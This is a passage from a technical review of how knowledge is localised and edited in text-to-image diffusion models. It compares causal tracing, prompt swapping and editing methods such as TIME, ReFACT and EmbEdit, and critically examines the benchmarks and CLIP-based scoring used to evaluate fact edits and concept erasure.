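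Restoring a single cross-attention layer generally failed, even though the prompt enters the U-Net only through these layers. The exception was the layer in the middle of the network, which recovered actions such as "a tiger running" when restored.

This has a fairly simple explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so restoring one leaves the other 15 receiving the corrupted prompt. A residual block processes image features that all the earlier layers have shaped. In the clean run, those features also come from a noisy image that contains more of the Van Gogh house as generation proceeds, so restoring the block at every step copies much of the house into the corrupted run. The block may therefore pass the style along without storing anything about it.

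In another test from the same paper, the experimenters replaced the whole caption's vectors with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In the examples they show, restoring a residual block still brought the object back. They take this as evidence that some activations act as signatures of visual attributes and can bypass the prompt. As with the earlier test, one would also expect this result if the activations already contained a partly drawn object.

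In the text encoder, by contrast, only one state could restore the picture, and it was the same for all four attributes. This state was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". Sample images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, showed the same pattern.

In the GPT-type models that Meng and colleagues traced, the important token position was the same, but the important layers differed in kind and depth. They were feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. CLIP's text encoder shares GPT-2's general design, so the difference may come from CLIP's training.

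The procedures also differ, which weakens the contrast. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains that experimenters tracing language models usually restore several adjacent layers at once, sometimes ten. The Stable Diffusion experiment restored only one layer at a time. If information about a subject builds up over several feed-forward layers, restoring ten together could reveal it even when restoring each alone would not.

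### Editing the traced layer

DiffQuickFix, the editing method in the 2023 paper, edits the encoder layer that tracing identified. A self-attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens and then multiplies the result by an output matrix, and DiffQuickFix changes only that matrix. To turn "Van Gogh" into "painting", it takes the vector that enters the matrix at the last subject token of the original caption. It then fits the matrix to map this vector to the old matrix's output for the replacement caption, using the same closed-form solution as TIME. The edit takes less than a second and needs no training images.

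The group tested five outdated facts, including the President of the United States and the British monarch. The CLIP score between the images and the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for the correct answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. When they erased 50 artists' styles together, the score between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

They also applied the formula to the other self-attention layers, numbered 1 to 11, but none of those edits worked, and the images stayed close to the unedited model's. This is a success for tracing, which had identified layer 0 before anyone edited it.

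However, the test covers only attention layers and one way of choosing the new output. Each encoder layer adds its output to the vector it receives. DiffQuickFix makes the edited layer return what it would have returned for "painting", but by layer 5, for example, the vector already contains what the earlier layers added for "Van Gogh". A method that searches for a stronger output might succeed there, so failure with this formula doesn't show that the layer can't be edited.

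In another of the paper's examples, an edit replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The U-Net could evidently still draw the tower, and the word "Paris" was enough to trigger it. This suggests that the edited encoder layer stores the link from a name to an appearance, while the appearance itself is stored in the U-Net.

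### Tracing newer models

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested how far these findings extend by adding OpenJourney (a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney images), SDXL, and DeepFloyd (an openly released model that uses a T5 text encoder). Samyadeep Basu was the first author of both papers.

The single location in the encoder appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd. Causal layers in the U-Net were common in the first two models but made up only about 5% of the layers in SDXL. In DeepFloyd, no U-Net layer had a strong effect.

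Basu and colleagues conclude that visual knowledge has a unique location in the text encoder only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. Their results fit this conclusion but come from very few models. SDXL may show no such location simply because restoring a layer in one of its two text encoders would leave the other's vectors corrupted.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Since tracing didn't work across models, Basu and colleagues introduced LocoGen, an experiment that changes the prompt instead of adding noise. Most cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones receive a prompt without the style, such as "a painting". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. Basu and colleagues call this a direct effect, in contrast to the indirect effects that tracing measures.

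LocoGen tests every window of m adjacent layers to find the smallest m that changes the picture enough. For styles and objects, it picks the window that most reduces the CLIP score with the original prompt. For facts, it picks the window that most raises the score with the updated answer. Testing only adjacent layers greatly shortens the search, since SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers form about 12 million possible sets of five but only 66 windows of five neighbours. However, LocoGen can't find controlling layers that lie far apart.

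The table gives the first layer of the controlling window in each model.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Window size | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 2 or 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 3 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 3 | depends on prompt | depends on prompt | depends on prompt |

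Two of the window sizes are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. For SDXL, the main text gives three layers for style and facts and five for objects, but a figure caption gives five for facts, and an appendix gives five for the model as a whole. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main text gives two layers for style, but the caption and the appendix give three. All of these windows are small, at most 7% of the layers in SDXL.

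In DeepFloyd, the position of the window depends on the prompt. The window starts at layer 6 for knowledge of the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president. For artistic style, it starts at layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet. An editor therefore can't reuse the layers found for one artist's style without checking them for the next artist.

Five people checked the results by comparing 132 pairs of images from the other four models, with one image in each pair made normally and the other with the swapped prompt. They rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu and colleagues report that 92.58% of ratings confirmed the effect, but this counts every rating above 1. Ratings of 4 or 5 are a better sign of control. They made up 87% of ratings for facts, 62% for objects and only 38% for styles, so the controlling layers control facts much more thoroughly than styles.

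For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the group also compared the key and value vectors within the layers for prompts with and without an artist's name, and ranked the 1,280 entries by how consistently they differed. Switching off the top 50 or 100 during generation reduced the artist's style. Switching off more reduced it further but also lowered image quality, probably because the same entries serve other purposes.

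### Blocks of a diffusion transformer

The natural unit to study in a diffusion transformer is a block, which contains attention and feed-forward layers. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three such models. PixArt-α (28 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks) receive the prompt through cross-attention, while FLUX (57 blocks) uses joint attention.

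Their method first measures how much each text token adds to the image features. An attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel. For image position i and token j, the contribution is

‖Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ W_Oʰ‖

where a is the attention weight in head h, v is the token's value vector and W_O is the head's output matrix. Zarei and colleagues average this over image positions, prompts and seeds, and rank the blocks. The ranking involves no intervention, so they test it by giving the top K blocks a neutral prompt, much as LocoGen does. For "the Batman walking through a desert", the neutral prompt is "a character walking through a desert". In FLUX the text vectors change from block to block, so they run the model on both prompts and copy the text vectors of the neutral run into the chosen blocks.

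The test set contains 1,279 targets, of which 1,108 are artists' styles. The rest are celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. In PixArt-α, intervening on four blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, according to a measure of style similarity. Removing Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. In FLUX, intervening on two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while knowledge about animals was spread across more blocks. In SANA, knowledge about most categories was concentrated in a small set of blocks.

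When given lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks each needed, GPT-4o described the artists who needed few blocks as more abstract and those who needed many as more detailed. The sample images fit this description, but one language model's description of a list of names is weak evidence.

For styles in PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison, with a brute-force search over every window of six adjacent blocks. The best window lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the six blocks with the highest contributions. The ranking therefore achieved 84% of the drop with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. It's a good shortcut, but how strongly a block attends to a name doesn't exactly match how much the block affects the picture.

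### Whether location predicts a successful edit

The localisation papers assume that finding where a model stores knowledge helps in editing it. Hase and colleagues tested that assumption in GPT-J, a language model also used in the earlier MEMIT work. They traced 652 facts that the model recalled correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers.

They measured both quantities as fractions. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring a layer recovers. In one of their examples, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and adding noise to the name cuts this to 0.001. If restoring a layer brought the probability back to 0.462, that layer would have a tracing effect of one half. The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves. An edit that raises this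 probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

In GPT-J, a larger tracing effect at a layer did not generally go with a higher rewrite score there, as it should if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

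These figures need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from failures at that one layer, which leaves little variation for tracing results to predict at the others. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another localisation method. A ceiling on one score is unlikely to explain all of these results.

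They also looked for a kind of edit that tracing would predict better. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer even with noise on the name, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It barely helped even with erasure, where finding the stored fact first seems most natural.

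None of the image papers above ran the same test, but their results suggest the same conclusion, because edits succeeded outside the location that tracing identified. Tracing found one important state in the encoder, in the first self-attention layer. For ReFACT, Arad and colleagues chose the layer by trying edits on a validation set, which led them to feed-forward layer 9 for one dataset and layer 7 for the other. ReFACT's efficacy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 98% and 93% on the two datasets. TIME edits cross-attention, which tracing had mostly found unimportant, and reached 83% efficacy on its own dataset in the same tests. EmbEdit works before the encoder's first layer.

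Arad and colleagues also used edits to compare layers directly. They edited one encoder layer at a time towards six emotions, such as anger and surprise, and generated 50 images of people for each emotion. Edits to the lower layers changed facial expressions most, whereas higher layers worked better for most of their other edits. This difference between layers fits poorly with the finding that one state is responsible for every attribute.

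### How the answers come apart

Tracing, prompt swapping and editing test different properties of a layer, and a made-up example shows how all three can give different results. Suppose each of 16 cross-attention layers can add to a running total, and the picture looks like a Van Gogh when the total reaches 6. Two layers add 4 each when they are given Van Gogh's name, and the other 14 add nothing.

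- *Tracing.* With the name corrupted, the total is 0. Restoring one of the two active layers raises it only to 4, so neither counts as causal. A later residual block that merely passes on the total of 8 does count, because restoring it brings the style back.
- *Prompt swapping.* Giving just one of the active layers a neutral prompt lowers the total from 8 to 4. The style disappears, so LocoGen settles on a single active layer, although restoring that same layer did not bring the style back.
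- *Editing.* An editor can leave both layers alone and make one of the other 14 add −3 when it reads the name. The total falls to 5 and the style disappears. Neither experiment would have pointed to that layer.

Hase and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis for language models, in which information about a fact builds up over many layers and an edit elsewhere can override what those layers have accumulated. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find their own hypothesis puzzling, since later layers usually depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

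Editing how a model draws Van Gogh's style requires a layer whose inputs distinguish him from other painters and whose output can affect the picture strongly enough. Many layers may meet both conditions even if they play no part in producing the style in the unedited model. Conversely, a layer that carries the style may be hard to edit. Basu and colleagues note that the U-Net layers identified by causal tracing contain nonlinear functions, which rule out a closed-form edit.

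Tracing still has some use. As Hase and colleagues point out, it helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But the layer with the largest tracing effect is not necessarily the best one to edit.

### The case for localising anyway

Basu and colleagues have a reasonable reply to at least part of this. LocoGen changes the inputs to the particular key and value matrices that an editor would rewrite. If swapping the prompt in two layers removes Van Gogh's style, then making those layers treat "Van Gogh" as "painting" should remove it too. This inference is much more direct than the one from restoring a residual block to editing the encoder.

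Basu and colleagues' editing method, LocoEdit, applies a closed-form edit like TIME's to the window that LocoGen found and leaves the other cross-attention layers unchanged. It worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL, although it weakened styles less in 2.1 and SDXL than in the other two. It also did little damage to images from ordinary prompts. In their tests on 320 captions, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a CLIP score of 30.04, compared with 29.99 after a style edit with LocoEdit and 29.61 after one with DiffQuickFix.

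In DeepFloyd, finding the layers that control an output was not enough to edit it. LocoGen found such layers for each prompt, but LocoEdit produced meaningless images when applied to them. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 text encoder, which reads in both directions, so tokens after "Van Gogh" also carry information about him. LocoGen replaces the vectors of the whole prompt, whereas LocoEdit remaps only the last token of the subject.

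A more modest claim is that localisation reduces side effects, training time and memory use. Zarei and colleagues erased the styles of 30 artists from PixArt-α with a version of Concept Ablation, training either the whole model or only the five blocks that ranked highest for each style. Both approaches removed the styles about equally well. Training only five blocks preserved other styles and general image quality better, ran 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

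This is useful to anyone who pays for the training, but it doesn't show that the choice of blocks mattered. Training five blocks changes fewer weights than training 28, so it might do less damage whichever blocks are chosen. Zarei and colleagues compared their five blocks with the full model but not with five other blocks. Basu and colleagues likewise compared LocoEdit with an edit of all the cross-attention layers, and only through sample images. The missing control is an edit of the same size in layers that the localiser ranked low, scored separately for each concept, as Hase and colleagues did for each fact in GPT-J.

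## Benchmark tests of changed facts, beside those for language models

Tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work, so researchers choose between editing methods by testing the edited models. For image models, they adopted three measures from language-model tests: efficacy, generality and specificity. However, the test procedures differ between the two kinds of model, and so does what a high score proves.

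### The same edit under two tests

Suppose an editor changes the Prime Minister of Japan from Shinzo Abe to Fumio Kishida, once in a language model and once in an image model.

CounterFact is the standard test set for language models, with about 22,000 records that Meng and colleagues published with ROME in 2022. Its new answers are deliberately false, so a model is unlikely to give them before the edit. A test in this style gives the edited model the start of a sentence, such as "The Prime Minister of Japan is", and compares the probabilities of two continuations. The edit counts as effective if "Kishida" is more probable than "Abe". Paraphrases of the sentence test generality. To test specificity, CounterFact uses neighbours, which are prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is still correct. A comparable prompt here would be "The president of the Liberal Democratic Party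 in 2015 was", and "Abe" should still be the more probable continuation.

This test is lenient. An edit passes if the model gives "Kishida" a probability of 0.02 and "Abe" 0.01, even though the model would most likely write something else. zsRE, an older question-answering dataset that editing researchers adapted, is stricter because each token of the new answer has to be the model's top choice. MEMIT's score of 96.7% after 10,000 edits comes from zsRE.

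For the image model, the closest counterpart is RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset that Arad and colleagues published with ReFACT. The tester generates 25 images from "The Prime Minister of Japan" with 25 fixed seeds. For each image, CLIP computes its similarity to the old description and to the new one, and the edit succeeds in that image if

CLIP(image, "Fumio Kishida") > CLIP(image, "Shinzo Abe")

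Efficacy is the share of images that pass. Five related prompts test generality. Another five, which the edit should not affect, test specificity with the inequality reversed.

Testing one edit takes 11 prompts and 275 images. A test as large as CounterFact would need about six million images for each method, which is why the image test sets are so small. RoAD has 100 entries, 90 for testing and 10 for tuning, although the paper also counts 46 roles and 64 appearances, which add up to 110. The role entries change who holds an office or plays a film character, and the appearance entries replace one object with another, such as an apple with an avocado.

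TIMED, the set that Orgad and colleagues published with TIME, has the same layout but uses 24 images per prompt. Most of its 147 entries change a default, so CLIP classifies each image as, for example, "a dog" or "a green dog". These edits are only loosely "facts", but CounterFact's records are also untrue.

### Baseline and oracle

Both image papers also score the unedited model in two ways: as a baseline, using the same prompts as the edited model, and as an oracle, using prompts that state the new fact, such as "Fumio Kishida as the Prime Minister of Japan". When the edit shouldn't change the image, there is no new fact to add to the prompt, so the baseline and the oracle have the same specificity.

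On TIMED, Orgad and colleagues measured 10.5% efficacy and 90.1% specificity for the unedited baseline model, where one might expect 0% and 100%. About one image in ten passed the efficacy test, and about as many failed the specificity test, for reasons unrelated to editing. The model may have drawn the new attribute by chance, or CLIP may have preferred the wrong description. The oracle reached 98.1% efficacy and 94.7% generality.

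Scores for edited language models also need to be compared with the unedited model's scores. On CounterFact, the unedited GPT-2 XL already preferred the false answer for 22.2% of the edit prompts. ROME raised efficacy to 100.0% and generality to 96.4%. Specificity fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%, so most of its shortfall from 100% was present before the edit.

The oracle scores high on TIMED partly because of how Orgad's group chose the entries. They gave the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 each entry's explicit prompts and kept the entry only if CLIP recognised the new description in at least 80% of the images, which removed 43 of the 147 entries. The filter is reasonable for edits that only redirect a phrase, but it also removes entries that the model drew correctly and CLIP failed to recognise. TIMED scores therefore describe performance on edits that are easy for the model to draw and for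 CLIP to recognise.

### Why TIME has different scores in different papers

TIME scored 88.1% efficacy, 69.0% generality and 68.3% specificity in its own paper, but 83.2%, 64.1% and 76.0% in the ReFACT paper. He and colleagues later tested it a third time for their EmbEdit paper. The table gives efficacy / generality / specificity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent, and the last column gives the difference between the edited and the unedited model.

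| Paper | CLIP model used as judge | Unedited | TIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME (2023) | ViT-B/32 | 10.5 / 12.3 / 90.1 | 88.1 / 69.0 / 68.3 | +77.6 / +56.7 / −21.8 |
| ReFACT (2023) | LAION ViT-G/14 | 4.3 / 6.2 / 95.7 | 83.2 / 64.1 / 76.0 | +79.0 / +57.9 / −19.7 |
| EmbEdit (2025) | ViT-B/32 | 11.0 / 12.0 / 88.6 | 87.2 / 69.9 / 66.5 | +76.1 / +57.9 / −22.1 |

The papers in the first two rows differ by almost five percentage points on efficacy and almost eight on specificity. Random seeds can't account for this gap. TIME's efficacy varied by about three points from seed to seed, so an average over 24 or 25 seeds should be accurate to within about one point.

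The test entries could also differ, because Arad and colleagues don't say which part of TIMED they used. Their oracle's generality of 93.3% suggests that they used the filtered set. With all 147 entries and the original judge, the oracle's generality could have been at most about 90%, since the 43 discarded entries each scored below 80%.

The remaining difference is the judge. Arad's group used a much larger CLIP model, which chose the old description more often in every comparison, including those for the unedited model. This lowered efficacy and generality and raised specificity. Subtracting the unedited model's scores brings the three papers to within about three points of each other on every measure. He et al. used the smaller CLIP model again and got almost the original scores. The subtraction is rough, because a judge may make different mistakes on edited and unedited images. Still,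 it's fairly clear that TIME worked about equally well in all three papers and that their raw scores can't be compared with each other.

The comparison within ReFACT's paper is fairer because one judge scored both methods. On TIMED, ReFACT reached 98.2% efficacy, 88.0% generality and 79.2% specificity, well ahead of TIME on the first two and slightly ahead on the third. On RoAD, ReFACT scored 93.4%, 86.8% and 95.4% on the same measures, while TIME scored 52.2%, 42.7% and 75.4%.

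TIME matches tokens that the old and new prompts share, but "apple" and "avocado" share none, so Arad and colleagues had to adapt it for RoAD. For roles they used prompts such as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States", and for objects they edited only the padding tokens that fill the unused part of a prompt. They tried three adaptations on the validation set and kept the best, which had a generality of 42%. RoAD therefore shows that TIME doesn't suit this kind of edit, but it isn't a fair test of editing cross-attention in general.

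### CLIP as a judge of facts

CLIP has to choose one of two descriptions, even if neither fits. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model draw Fumio Kishida as prime minister instead of Shinzo Abe, but it fails and the model draws an unknown man in a suit. If CLIP gives this image a similarity of 0.19 to "Fumio Kishida" and 0.18 to "Shinzo Abe", the edit still passes.

*Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes an adaptive CLIP threshold. An image has to match the new description better than it matches the old one, and closely enough to pass the threshold.

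The paper also introduces CAKE, a dataset that assigns well-known roles to famous people at random. Some of its prompts paraphrase the role, and others contain two edited roles. The two-role prompts are a useful addition because a model might draw the new prime minister correctly on his own but mix up the faces when the prompt also includes the new president.

The specificity test is just as lenient. After an edit to the Prince of Wales, an image for "Prince Harry" counts as undamaged if CLIP scores it as closer to "Prince Harry" than to "Prince William", so an image of a different red-haired man could pass. The edits in which ReFACT gave a celebrity glasses and also changed the face could pass too, because if both descriptions name the celebrity and only one mentions glasses, CLIP's choice will depend mostly on the glasses.

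In one of Arad and colleagues' experiments, the score went up while the pictures got worse. They adapted DreamBooth, which ties a person or object to a new token, to compare it with ReFACT on RoAD's validation set. Replacing DreamBooth's original settings with better ones raised the combined score for generality and specificity from 75.7% to 81.4%, but the tuned model had overfitted to its training pictures. Given prompts for a vase of sunflowers or Van Gogh's sunflowers, with the new token standing for orchids, it left out the vase and the painting style and produced nearly the same orchids each time. It also drew orchids for "A marigold". A classifier that only has to distinguish sunflowers from orchids would still mark most of these images correct.

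CLIP's reliability also depends on what it has to recognise. He et al. checked 100 of its judgments about whether a person in an image was male or female and found no mistakes. Telling two Japanese politicians apart is harder, so a similar check would be useful for that task.

### Newer models and repeated edits

He and colleagues tested EmbEdit, which changes only a word's entry in the embedding table, on three generators. They compared single edits, where the model returns to its original weights before the next edit, with sequential edits, which accumulate in one model. The scores below are for TIMED, again as efficacy / generality / specificity in percent.

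| Model | Method | Single edits | Sequential edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TIME | 87.2 / 69.9 / 66.5 | only noise |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ReFACT | not tested | 76.4 / 70.8 / 74.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | EmbEdit | 93.2 / 82.7 / 77.1 | 96.6 / 86.4 / 69.9 |
| SDXL | TIME | 81.0 / 51.4 / 79.4 | only noise |
| SDXL | ReFACT | not tested | 51.4 / 35.9 / 90.6 |
| SDXL | EmbEdit | 92.9 / 77.9 / 87.7 | 90.6 / 89.2 / 76.9 |
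| FLUX.1 dev | EmbEdit | 98.1 / 68.4 / 73.4 | 95.8 / 65.4 / 70.7 |

For single edits, TIME and EmbEdit had higher specificity on SDXL than on the older model. He and colleagues suggest that SDXL's two text encoders keep changes local. Weaker edits would explain the higher specificity at least as well, since both methods also had lower generality on SDXL. TIME needed new settings to work on SDXL.

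EmbEdit's lead is somewhat suspect because He and colleagues changed the test. They removed "puppy" from the prompts that should change when an editor edits "dog", because the two words mean different things. EmbEdit changes only the embedding of "dog", so it cannot affect a prompt that says only "puppy" and would have failed that part of the test. Orgad and colleagues had included such prompts on purpose, and Arad and colleagues show that ReFACT's edit of "A Cat" carries over to kittens. He and colleagues also list 27 edits they considered unsuitable, including blue bananas and square pizzas. Several are hard to judge, such as changing "subway" to "subway pizza", because "subway" can also mean a train.

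One of their complaints about TIMED is plainly right. TIMED was designed for single edits, and its entries can contradict each other when one model receives them all. One entry makes pedestals wooden, while another makes plinths wooden and requires the output for "pedestal" to stay the same. Whatever the model draws, it fails one of the two tests unless the tester makes an exception, as He and colleagues did.

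On RoAD, again with repeated edits to one model, ReFACT scored 92.3 / 83.5 / 80.4% and EmbEdit 91.2 / 82.4 / 88.2%. According to the paper's text, EmbEdit wins on all three measures, but these figures show a clear win only on specificity, the third. ReFACT leads on the other two by about one point, which is too small a difference to rank the methods on 91 entries.

The evidence on ReFACT is mixed too. It held up well over Arad and colleagues' 90 edits. Its efficacy also held up in He's tests on RoAD, but its specificity was 17 points below the unedited model's, compared with only 4 points for single edits in the original paper. So the repeated edits probably did cause damage, mostly to images that should have stayed the same.

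TIME's collapse into noise depends partly on whether the edits are made in sequence or all at once. Orgad and colleagues had made 82 TIMED edits in one step, by adding them all to the same formula and raising the penalty λ from 0.1 to 1,000. The model still produced pictures, with 89% efficacy and 75% generality, but specificity fell to 47%. Sequential editing probably does more damage because each edit is kept close only to the matrix left by the previous one, so the weights can drift further and further from the original.

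EmbEdit doesn't have this problem, since edits to different words change different rows of the table. In a separate test with batches of 5 to 70 edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, its efficacy stayed between 93% and 99%. Specificity was between 61% and 66% and didn't get worse as the batch grew. (The paper's main results give the noise-producing TIME model a normal CLIP score of 30.75 and EmbEdit an abysmal 18.92. Since EmbEdit scored above 30 in the batch test, someone has probably put these numbers in the wrong columns.)

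Liu and Wang report that their entity-aware text alignment supports large-scale and continual editing while preserving unrelated content. They worry that an edit may damage a model's images of other named people, which benchmarks can miss. RoAD, for example, checks five prompts per edit for such damage, so an edit could damage images of a person those prompts don't cover without affecting the score.

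### Consequences of a changed fact

*MQuAKE* (2023), by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, tests whether a language model can answer questions that combine two or more facts, at least one of which an edit has changed. For example, if an edit gives Japan a new prime minister, the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. Models edited with the tested methods usually recalled the edited fact but failed badly on the combined questions.

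Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) test a wider range of consequences with RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits that they introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Some of its questions have answers that follow logically from the new fact, and others refer to the same person by another name. It also tests whether facts that the edit should not affect stay the same, such as Japan's capital after an edit that changes its prime minister.

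The main image benchmarks barely test this. RoAD's entry "Heir apparent to the British throne" comes closest, because the model has to know that the heir apparent and the Prince of Wales are usually the same person. He and colleagues tried ten multi-step cases with EmbEdit and report that the method doesn't support them. In the case they show, they edited "Jason Alexander" to produce Tom Hanks and then asked for "George Costanza eating an apple". Alexander played Costanza in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, but the edit did not carry over to the character.

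It isn't obvious that editing the actor should also have changed George Costanza, since someone could reasonably want the character to look the same. The model may also never have drawn him by way of the actor's name, because it would have learned his face directly from photographs captioned "George Costanza". A fair multi-step test for images would need its own oracle, to show that the unedited model can draw "the spouse of the Prime Minister of Japan" when the relevant facts are in the prompt. Without one, a failure could mean that the edit was shallow or that the model never combined such facts.

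In both fields, changing the prompt competes well with changing the weights. On RippleEdits, a simple baseline that states the new fact in the language model's prompt did better overall than the methods that change weights. *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing* reports a similar result for images. Its method, MPE, finds and rewrites the outdated part of a prompt, and it beat the earlier model editors overall. In effect, MPE automates the oracle, though it suits only a hosted service.

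### Fluency, image quality and distributions

An edit can produce the intended answer and still damage the rest of the output. CounterFact has the edited language model write longer passages and measures how varied their word sequences are, since a damaged model tends to repeat itself. It also compares the passages with reference texts about subjects for which the new fact is true. For example, if an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, a passage about the Space Needle should read like one about something in Paris.

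For images, the corresponding check uses FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions. Orgad and colleagues applied each of the 104 TIMED edits to a fresh model, generated about 289 images with each edited model and pooled the results. FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10. Making roses blue should not improve other pictures, so a difference this small is best ignored. Pooling also hides isolated failures, because a single ruined model contributes less than 1% of the images. Pooled FID can still detect widespread damage. It rose to 17.56 on RoAD, where TIME sometimes produced incoherent pictures.

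These numbers are even harder to compare between papers than the editing scores. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 12.67 in the TIME paper, which used 30,000 captions, and 40.13 in the EmbEdit paper, which used about 3,000. Its CLIP score is 31.24 in the TIME paper and 26.50 in the ReFACT paper, which used a different CLIP model.

Image benchmarks also test distributions, which the fact-editing benchmarks for language models mostly leave out. "The Prime Minister of Japan" has one right answer, whereas "a CEO" should produce both men and women. If F is the percentage of images that show women, Orgad's group measure bias as

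Δ = |F − 50| / 50

and average it over professions. A perfectly balanced model would not score zero, because they computed Δ from 40 images at a time, and 40 tosses of a fair coin give an expected value of about 0.13. Their oracle, which received "male" or "female" at random in each prompt, scored 0.14. TIME's average of 0.28 is therefore closer to the achievable minimum than it looks.

The average also hides differences between professions. TIME reduced the share of women among teachers from 85% to 35%, which counts as an improvement because 35% is closer to 50%, but it reduced the share among nurses only from 100% to 92%. The balance also depends on the prompt's wording, even in the unedited model, where "A painting of a baker" produced 36% women and "a baker in the workplace" produced 76%, so an edit that balances one prompt may not balance the profession as a whole.

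The papers' rankings conflict. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, UCE reduced bias much more than TIME did. In tests on six professions, He and colleagues found less bias with TIME (average Δ of 0.31) than with UCE (0.39), and the least with EmbEdit (0.12). They describe generating 144 images per profession, but several of their percentages for UCE, such as 65.38% for hairdressers, can't come from a whole number of images out of 144. Those percentages would fit samples of fewer than 30. If UCE's scores do come from samples that small, they aren't good evidence against it.

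EmbEdit's average of 0.12 also depends on manual tuning for each profession. When He et al. used a formula to set the strength of the edit instead, the average was 0.44, and 92% of the generated housekeepers were still women.

### Testing what the model produces unaided

Researchers have also questioned language-editing benchmarks. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited language models one fact at a time and then had them answer questions freely. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

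Yang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to teacher forcing. To score the answer "Fumio Kishida" this way, a tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks whether it predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the model would have answered "Shinzo Abe". It gets the first name wrong, but the tester then supplies "Fumio", which makes "Kishida" easy to predict. If each name is one token, a completely wrong answer scores 50%. The test also ends where the correct answer ends, so it doesn't detect whether the model would have added "or Shinzo Abe". They also found that current methods failed drastically after only 1,000 sequential edits.

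Image benchmarks avoid this flaw because the edited model starts from noise and has to produce the whole picture without seeing any part of the right one. TIMED and RoAD have therefore tested free generation from the start. But they give a hint to the judge, CLIP, which only has to choose between two possible answers, much as CounterFact compares only two continuations. A tester could instead show the image to a model or a person who doesn't know about the edit and ask for the name of the person shown, so that a picture of an unknown man in a suit would count as a failure.

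## Benchmark tests of erased concepts and of side effects

When an edit is meant to make a model depict Fumio Kishida as prime minister, testers can look for him in the images. A request to erase Van Gogh does not specify what should replace him, so testers check whether the concept is gone and what else has changed. They need the second check because a model that returned a grey square for every prompt would pass the first.

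### Is the concept gone?

Researchers usually test object erasure with an image classifier, which checks whether the erased object still appears in generated images. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and generated 500 images per class. They then used ResNet-50, a classifier trained on labelled photographs, to identify the most likely object in each image. On average, the classifier's top prediction was the erased object in 2.6% of the images, compared with 78.2% for the unedited model and 12.6% for ESD-u.

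Such scores need a baseline for each object. The classifier recognised a cassette player in only 15.6% of the unedited model's images, so there was little to erase. The score also uses only the classifier's top label, so a misshapen French horn that it labels a trombone counts as erased.

The choice of test matters even more. UCE left the erased object recognisable in 2.6% of images here, in 14% in Sun and colleagues' tests for OCE, and in 41.8% on EraseBench, the benchmark introduced in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. A language model wrote EraseBench's prompts with varying length and detail, which probably makes erasure harder. The tests also use different objects and classifiers, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

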